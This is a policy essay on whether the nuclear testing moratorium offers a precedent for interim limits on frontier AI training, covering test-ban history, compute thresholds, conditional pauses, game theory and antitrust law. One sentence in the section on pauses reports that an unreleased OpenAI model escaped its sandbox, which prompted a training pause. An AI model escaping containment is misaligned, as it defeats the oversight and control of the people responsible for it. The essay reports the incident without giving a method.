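# The nuclear testing moratorium as a precedent for interim limits on frontier AI development

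## The test ban and the proposed limits on AI training

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, everywhere. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force because it still lacks nine required ratifications. Testing has still nearly stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996 and have tested on ten occasions since, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Only North Korea has tested this century.

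Some researchers who fear what advanced AI could do want governments to stop the largest AI training runs by international agreement. No such agreement exists, and one may be years away. The history of nuclear testing suggests another possibility, interim restraint, which means holding back from an activity before a binding agreement against it is in force. Whether this could work for AI depends on what made it work for nuclear testing and how far the same conditions hold for AI.

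### Why states test nuclear weapons

A nuclear test is the deliberate detonation of a nuclear weapon, either to learn something about the weapon or to communicate a political message (Union of Concerned Scientists, *What Is Nuclear Testing?*, 2023). Steve Fetter's *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (1992) found that most American tests were done to develop warheads for new missiles and other delivery vehicles, and that each new warhead took at least half a dozen tests. States also tested to check ageing weapons, to make weapons safer, to see what a nuclear blast does to military equipment, and for a while to find out whether nuclear explosives could dig canals. Few tests were for checking old weapons, and by Fetter's account a test revealed an unsuspected problem in a stockpiled American weapon only once.

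The political motive for testing was strongest at the start. Fetter judged that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China conducted their first tests as much to tell the world that they had the bomb as to find out whether it worked. The motive persists. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, describes tests and threats to test as ways to apply geopolitical pressure.

Sources disagree about how much a test ban prevents. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, a history that draws on CTBTO material, credits the treaty with making it almost impossible for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them. Fetter argued that a competent state could build a simple bomb and trust it without a test, and that most countries were held back by a lack of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The cases of Sweden, Israel and South Africa favour Fetter's view. Sweden reportedly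 designed a bomb in the 1950s and had high confidence in it without testing. Israel reportedly has advanced weapons and has no known test. The UN history itself records that South Africa acquired nuclear weapons without any publicly known test.

A test ban does constrain the development of new and more advanced warheads. Fetter wrote in 1992 that nearly everyone agreed on this, and Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, still counts it as a main benefit of the testing taboo. A state that stops testing therefore keeps its existing arsenal but gives up most of its chances to improve the warheads. This makes the test ban look like a model for AI, where the proposed limits would also leave existing systems in use and stop the next generation.

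### From the partial ban to the present halt

The first nuclear test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Public alarm grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow to work out a ban on all tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, they could not agree about on-site inspections and settled for a partial ban that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the seas. The nuclear powers then continued testing underground. Between 1955 and 1989 they averaged 55 tests a year.

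National governments eventually ended this by halting their own tests. On 5 October 1991 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, a declared halt that the declaring party can end when it chooses, and invited the United States to join. France declared its own in April 1992. In the United States, Congress forced the matter by passing a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law in October 1992. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993. Negotiations on the CTBT began only in January 1994.

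The halts in testing were incomplete while the treaty was being negotiated. China kept testing, and France resumed in September 1995 despite a consumer boycott, then stopped for good the following January. China exploded its last device in July 1996 and announced that it would not test after September. When India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day.

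Less than two years later India and Pakistan tested, each on two days in May 1998, and each then declared a moratorium of its own. North Korea followed with six tests between 2006 and 2017. Eight states in all have known tests to their name:

| State | Last known test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, now Russia | October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in 2023 |
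| United Kingdom | November 1991 | Ratified in 1998 |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed in 1996; the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified in 1998 |
| China | July 1996 | Signed, has not ratified |
| India | May 1998 | Has not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Has not signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | Has not signed |

Of the eight states that have declared nuclear tests, only Britain and France are currently ratifying states of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The other six include every state whose return to testing would worry the rest most. Five of them have nevertheless refrained from testing for more than 25 years, although President Donald Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume American tests.

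### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state joins a treaty like the CTBT in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which shows that it is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that a signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. The gap between the two steps gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any necessary laws. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds majority of the Senate, where the CTBT received 48 votes in favor and 51 against in 1999.

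A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. For many treaties, this happens once a certain number of states have ratified. The CTBT's negotiators set a much harder condition by listing 44 states with nuclear technology in an annex to the treaty and requiring all of them to ratify. Any one of these "Annex 2 states" can therefore keep the treaty out of force for everyone by refusing.

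The overall count is therefore a poor measure of how close the treaty is to entering into force. Tonga signed and ratified in 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026), but it is not one of the 44 states whose ratification is required. Thirty-five of those 44 have ratified. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

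The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions. In July 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were operating, although the treaty had not entered into force. On-site inspections can begin only after entry into force.

### What a limit on AI training would restrict

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists largely of parameters, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers from data, and for a frontier model that computation is enormous.

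The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. ("FLOPs" or "FLOP/s" usually refers to speed, in operations per second.) A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is banned, or must be declared and monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most fully worked-out draft of an AI agreement, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at half that speed, one chip would need about 63 years to reach the limit, and a thousand chips would need a little over three weeks. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed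 limit.

A limit on training runs may not cover post-training or inference. Post-training is the further training of a finished model, for instance to make it follow instructions or work through hard problems step by step. Inference is running the model, which the developer's computers do each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Both use the same kinds of chips as the original training run.

The case for limiting training compute rests mainly on the fact that outsiders can count chips. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt, attribute AI progress to more chips and better algorithms. Algorithms are ideas, which are hard to track, but frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by a small number of companies. Inspectors can in principle find these chips, follow new ones from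 the factory and check what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms, because otherwise models trained below the compute threshold would keep getting better. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds too, in the European Union's AI Act and in an American executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025.

The proposed limit is not a measure of danger. Scher and colleagues admit that no one knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their limit low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and calls the approach imprecise. It argues that much of the danger will probably come from post-training or inference on models that already exist, and that better algorithms will probably allow dangerous training runs on less and less compute. It defends thresholds because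 they are easier to agree on and to check than alternatives such as requiring a full argument for the safety of every frontier model, and it argues that this matters a lot between states that distrust each other.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a plan with the same basic structure. It would ban training above a threshold, monitor chips, and limit research that would undermine the ban. It would still allow existing systems to run, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that judgement is wrong, halting new training runs would not reduce the danger from those systems.

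Engineers test a nuclear weapon after they have designed and built it, but they create an AI model by training it. A government that gives up testing can still build warheads of a design it trusts, while a developer that gives up large training runs cannot produce new models of that size. Developers would therefore give up more under the limit on AI than governments did under the test ban, at least if they expect their next model to come from a larger run.

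### The proposal and the argument for it

Most published plans for limiting AI begin with an agreement. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats international agreements as essential even for a short pause, but does not settle which activities a pause would prohibit or how governments should respond to violations. The closest precedent for *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is perhaps START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their strategic nuclear forces. START ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. It is a useful model for the terms of a binding agreement, but much less useful for the period before one exists.

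Under the proposal, states or companies would hold back from the largest training runs before any treaty binds them. A government could declare a moratorium or pass one into law, as the United States did for nuclear testing in 1992, and companies could make their own pledges. If negotiators produced a treaty text, states could sign it and observe its main limit during a lengthy ratification process. Monitoring could also start before the treaty took effect.

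The argument that this might hold is an argument by analogy with the test ban. It has six premises:

1. A halt can be voluntary. The Soviet Union, France and the United States declared halts to testing before there was a treaty to sign, and governments or AI companies could do the same with large training runs.
2. Signature adds weight. A state that has signed the CTBT has a duty not to defeat its purpose, even though the treaty is not in force, and a signed agreement on AI training would create a similar duty.
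3. Cheating can be seen. Monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and a large training run needs so many chips that outsiders could detect it too.
4. Verification, the work of gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties keep to an agreement, can come first. States built most of the CTBT's monitoring network without waiting for entry into force, and they could begin tracking chips before an AI agreement takes effect.
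5. Few actors matter. Eight states account for all known nuclear tests, and most frontier AI development takes place in two countries, the United States and China.
6. Nobody gains much by racing first. France and China fitted in their last tests shortly before the CTBT opened for signature, and the treaty went ahead regardless; a developer that rushed through one last large training run would likewise gain too little to spoil the limit.

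If these premises are true, interim restraint on the largest training runs could hold without a binding agreement. Each premise contains one claim about nuclear history and one about AI, and either can be false, so each premise will need its own test. The premises also depend on one another. For example, if outsiders cannot detect cheating, there is little point in building the verification system early.

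The argument might fail even if all six premises are true. Fetter wrote in 1992 that weapon development had come to a standstill in both Russia and the United States, and that neither needed new designs for a stable deterrent. If the main nuclear powers stopped testing because they had little left to gain from it, their restraint is weak evidence that companies and governments would limit AI training when they expect to gain a great deal from the next run.

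## Voluntary halts: what makes them hold or fail

A party that adopts a moratorium publicly declares a halt but stays free to end it. The declaration matters because a rival cannot respond to a halt it has not heard of. The Soviet Union had already gone almost a year without a test when Gorbachev announced his moratorium in October 1991, but only the announcement gave Washington something to answer. A state that ends its own moratorium faces only damage to its reputation and whatever its rivals do next, whereas testing in breach of a treaty in force would break international law.

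Moratoria differ in how far they depend on other parties. In a unilateral moratorium, a party stops for its own reasons and doesn't resume even if others continue or restart. In a reciprocal one, it may resume if others do. A conditional moratorium begins only once the others stop, and until then it is only a promise. Governments have often combined these types, and the combination considerably affected how their halts ended.

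### The halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. It reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both went ahead with series they had already planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

President Dwight Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend US testing for a year from the day test-ban negotiations opened, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, and to renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its obligation, but he did not resume testing. None of the three powers then exploded a nuclear device for almost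 three years.

The promises grew looser as the halt went on. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal American pledge expire and promised only to give notice before any new test. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It tested two days later, and the United States followed within the month. Spaulding (2026) writes in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that testing resumed "with alacrity".

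This halt ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. Disputes over how to detect small underground explosions had held up the negotiations in Geneva, but better monitoring would not have prevented an open resumption. The halt failed mainly because both sides still had a great deal to learn from testing, as their new missiles needed new warheads. When Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume, the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in a note that this would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev overruled him.

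### The Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987

In his first year in office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would begin unilaterally and run to the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined.

President Ronald Reagan's administration declined to join the Soviet halt. Its officials argued that a country which relied on nuclear weapons had to test them, that nobody could adequately verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests. They invited Soviet observers to a test in Nevada instead. The United States conducted more than 20 tests during the halt, while the Soviet Union conducted none. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, including after the Chernobyl accident, but in December 1986 his government announced that it would resume testing after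 the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February.

Gorbachev's testing halt lasted almost 19 months without changing American policy, but it did have some effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union kept to its halt and accepted monitoring. The House dropped the measure only as Reagan prepared to meet Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Six years later Congress passed a moratorium into law. The Soviet halt gave American opponents of testing an argument they had lacked, though it would be too much to credit it with that law.

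### The halts since the early 1990s

Gorbachev's second attempt at a testing halt, in October 1991, was partly a reply to President Bush, who had announced large cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons a week earlier. The Soviet Union also gave up less than it had in the first halt, because protests had already stopped testing at Semipalatinsk, its main test site, and Kazakhstan's leader had closed the site that August.

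The American law of 1992 halted testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 further tests, mostly to make weapons safer. From 30 September 1996 it banned American tests altogether, unless another state tested after that date. Congress had thus written a unilateral halt that would later become reciprocal. Britain tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British testing too and left Britain no choice.

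Clinton gave up the 15 permitted tests in July 1993, on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October, but Clinton extended the halt and kept it through the French tests of 1995–96. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the statutory ban under the terms of the 1992 law, but the United States still did not test. For most of its life, the American halt has depended on successive presidents choosing not to use foreign tests as an excuse to resume.

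In 1961, the Soviet Union justified its return to testing partly by pointing to a handful of French tests, but after 1993, tests by China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea did not lead any of the established powers to resume. Although several of the modern halts were reciprocal on paper, in practice they have worked like separate unilateral halts, each with its own reasons.

### What separates the lasting halt from the others

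| | 1958–61 | 1985–87 | Since the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the main rivals stop? | Yes, but not France | No | Yes, all five established powers by 1996 |
| Did they expect much from further tests? | Yes | The United States did | Much less |
| Were talks on a ban under way? | Yes | No | Yes, from 1994 |
| Did laws or site closures make resuming harder? | No | No | Yes, for some |
| How did it end? | The Soviet Union resumed | The Soviet Union resumed after the United States kept testing | It has not ended |

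The low value that the main powers put on further tests seems to best explain why the later testing halt has lasted. Talks and participation by the main rivals do not explain much, because the 1958 halt included the main rivals and had talks from the start, yet it still ended. Law did more to start the later American halt than to keep it going, since the halt continued after the legal ban lapsed in 1998.

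The end of the Cold War, the obvious rival explanation, is probably why the halts began, at least for Washington and Moscow, but it explains less well why they lasted. The timing fits well, since the Soviet Union broke up two months after Gorbachev's announcement, and an American Congress that no longer faced a Soviet arms build-up passed its law the next year. Relations between Washington and Moscow have since become as hostile as at many points in the Cold War, yet neither is known to have exploded a weapon. India and Pakistan never had a comparable peace. They fought in the Kargil mountains a year after their tests, but both kept their moratoria.

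India's restraint also counts against the view that states stop testing when they have nothing left to learn. India has tested rarely, and in 2009 a scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests said its hydrogen bomb had fallen short of the intended yield. India therefore had something to gain from another test but still held back. Here the drawbacks of testing seem to matter more than the lack of benefit. Spaulding describes nuclear testing as a taboo, and North Korea has been called a rogue state for breaking it. He also cites public opposition, especially near the old test sites. In 2025, for example, Nevada's legislature voted unanimously against any return to testing there.

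Spaulding argues that the advanced powers have refrained from testing mainly because laboratory experiments and computing now do most of what tests once did. He also argues that the United States has perhaps the most to lose from a general return to testing, because newer nuclear states would use it to catch up. The leader therefore benefits from the halt, and the states behind it can accept being behind because a country needs only enough working warheads to deter an attack. AI developers are in a different position, because a company with the third-best model has no such deterrent and loses customers to the company with the best one.

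Halts were easiest to maintain when the parties had little to gain from breaking them, and neither negotiations nor solemn declarations offset a large expected gain. This suggests that the expected gain mattered more than either, but three episodes cannot establish which condition made a halt hold, particularly because several conditions changed at once around 1991.

### The 2023 letter and the company frameworks

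In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public, last at least six months, include every key developer, and be verifiable by outsiders. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

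Mistrust may be only part of the reason the letter failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A developer who believed this would have refused to pause even with a guarantee that everyone else would stop, so the letter's failure is weaker evidence of mistrust than it looks.

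Some companies had meanwhile begun to publish their own rules for when they would hold back. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This amounted to a unilateral moratorium that the company itself would trigger. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the replacement policy, Anthropic promises to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts.

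Other companies had earlier adopted rules that took their rivals' conduct into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

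These clauses resemble the escape clause in the American law of 1992, but that clause depended on another state's nuclear explosion, a single event that everyone can recognise. Under these clauses, a company must judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", with limited information and when it would profit from finding them poor. When the American condition was met in 1998, the government kept its halt anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the law. It would be optimistic to expect a company in a close commercial race to do the same.

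### Promises to stop if others stop

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, published *When AI builds itself*. It warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, and argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. If verification systems existed, it said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

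This is a heavily hedged conditional moratorium. The company only "expects" to act, which is less than a commitment, and the verification systems do not exist. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the statement never mentions China, without which he thinks a global pause is out of reach. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes with some scepticism that Anthropic released two new models five days after publishing the statement. The release did not break the promise, because a conditional promise does not restrict a developer until its conditions are met, and none had been.

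Rival developers' positions overlap more than their public quarrels suggest. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. In June, by Fudan University's account, OpenAI argued that elected governments should set the pace of AI development, rather than any single company. By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved closer to Anthropic's position, telling staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026). When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his plan to "pace the frontier" that month, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, responded favourably.

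They favoured something short of a halt. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said it did not mean stopping training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The June statement had covered slowing down as well as pausing, so the two are not strictly inconsistent, but Anthropic now looks less likely to join a full pause.

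OpenAI's recent proposals are also collective. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale and not cross agreed capability levels until safety monitoring is good enough. The Chinese technology writer 苏 (2026) reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* that critics suspected OpenAI of using shared limits to buy itself time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that Pachocki conceded perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The nuclear moratorium was simpler than a limit of this kind because it forbade an act that everyone can recognise.

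OpenAI and Anthropic each paused briefly on their own while they discussed stopping together. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later disclosed a September pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which 凤凰网 reports it described as having a real competitive cost. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. So far, frontier developers have carried out short unilateral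 halts but not larger conditional ones.

### Why everyone can end up waiting

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between pausing and training. The numbers below are illustrative. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A trains** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do best if both pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and only 3 by training, so A has no reason to cheat. But if B trains, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by training, so A should train too. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both train, and the result depends on what each player expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to pause.

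If two AI developers are both training models and each sincerely promises to pause once the other has paused, each will see the other still training and continue. Both can keep their promises forever without either pausing. Conditional promises show that both developers would prefer a mutual pause, but they don't establish how to reach one. Either one developer has to pause first, or both have to pause on a fixed date. Eisenhower's 1958 offer set such a date, the opening day of the Geneva talks, which may be why it produced a halt when the Soviet announcement that March had not.

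The developers may be in a worse game than this one. If the value of being the only one to train rises from 3 to 5, each player does better by training whatever the other does, although both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a promise to pause if the other pauses is not believable, because once B stops, A does best by continuing. Anthropic describes incentives close to these, warning that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

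A pause can hold if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each side can see what the other did and responds to a breach by training in every later round. Breaking the pause then yields 5 once and 2 in each later round, while keeping it yields 4 every time. Cheating therefore gains 1 at first and loses 2 in each later round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one in three. Nuclear testing fit this pattern of repeated choices, since a state that secretly tested for a few months got a better warhead but did not thereby win the Cold War. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a model that can speed up the building of its successor might give its owner a lead that the others never close, leaving no later round in which to punish the breach.

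The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that is sceptical of pauses, treats the incentive to defect as nearly decisive. It argues that even if others could reliably detect a breach, no one could enforce a pause on a large and unwilling government. That is true, but it was equally true of nuclear testing. No one could have forced the United States, Russia or China to keep their halts, yet they have kept them for decades. Lack of enforcement makes a pause fail only when a breach would bring large gains, so the objection depends on how much there is to gain from breaking an AI pause.

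### Whether a lone pause only changes who leads

Anthropic concedes that one developer could pause immediately but says this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, since it would "change who the front-runner is" and little else. Felstead agrees. A pause by only the careful companies could even be harmful, because the least careful would catch up. Kaplan defends the February policy change on the same grounds.

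Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try hard for an international deal. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The Soviet testing halt of 1985 was roughly this plan, and it offers the plan some support. The United States did not follow and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 19 months, but the attempt did it no obvious lasting harm. An AI leader would have less time to spare. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a 19-month pause would use up the whole lead.

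Amodei replies that a company can lead others by example. He says recruits choose the employer with the better safety practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in those practices. There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and so far companies have most readily copied measures that require little sacrifice.

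Amodei grants that setting an example works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this point against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if a company can influence others from second place, it has less need to race for first, and that racing pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei's concession also weakens the objection to lone pauses, because a developer that falls from first to second loses revenue and some influence but can still set an example.

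How much a company loses by pausing alone depends on how long it pauses. Anthropic has committed on its own to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research, and proposes that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects of these waits using a forecasting model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasting model, but it suggests that companies acting alone will take only small steps, well short of what they ask of everybody.

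Outsiders have a further reason to distrust a joint halt when the leader proposes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the man calling for slower AI development runs Anthropic, the company in the lead, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint halt would preserve Anthropic's lead, as the testing halt preserved America's. This gives rivals grounds to refuse, though it does not make the proposal wrong. A pause by the leader alone would not give them those grounds, and it would be believable because the leader would be giving up some of its advantage.

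The objection seems right about a long pause by a single company but fairly weak against a short one. It also has less force when a government stops every developer on its territory at once, because domestic developers keep their positions relative to one another and only foreign competitors can gain.

### The antitrust problem

If lone pauses are weak and conditional promises leave each company waiting for the others, companies could agree to stop together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is in form an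 agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead shows that the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still hold back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence of an unlawful agreement.

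Arguing that a halt is needed for safety might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who are not bound by any federal promise of leniency. Many would advise against signing even if they expected to win.

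Amodei asked Washington in September for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a run is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Both men have a point, because a company needs no permission to be more careful on its own but may well need it to promise a competitor that it will stop.

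Antitrust law was no obstacle to the nuclear testing moratorium, because it does not apply to a state that suspends its own weapons programme. Governments could also remove this obstacle to a pause by AI developers. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, could state when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest fix is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely option in the near term.

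Congress could model a limit on AI training on the 1992 American law that restricted nuclear testing. It could ban training runs above a threshold for a fixed period, then extend the ban for as long as no foreign developer exceeds the same threshold. All American companies would stop on the same day, so none would have to wait for or negotiate with another. The foreign condition would be harder to write than it was in 1992, because Congress would need a way to detect large training runs abroad.

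## A treaty signed but not in force

A government that declares a moratorium usually takes on no legal duty. In one exception, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The halts of the early 1990s are harder to interpret as binding, because most were temporary or conditional. Signing a treaty creates a clearer duty. The five established nuclear powers all signed the CTBT on the day it opened for signature, and they have had some legal duty to the other signatories ever since, although lawyers disagree about its extent.

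### The condition for entry into force

Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that, under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has ratified it. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty in Geneva, chose these states by a formula. Annex 2 of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names the conference members that took part in its 1996 session and had a power or research reactor listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The formula covered India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without singling them out. It also covered Bangladesh, Vietnam and Zaire, which had research reactors but no weapons.

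The states that have ratified cannot easily relax this condition, because the treaty lets its parties propose amendments only after it has entered into force. Article XIV provides for conferences on speeding up ratification, and states have held them about every two years since 1999, but a conference can only urge the holdouts to ratify.

### What a signatory owes

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

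Under that proviso, Britain and France, which have ratified the CTBT, could argue after thirty years that the delay has released them. Oddly, the United States and China cannot make that argument, because they have only signed.

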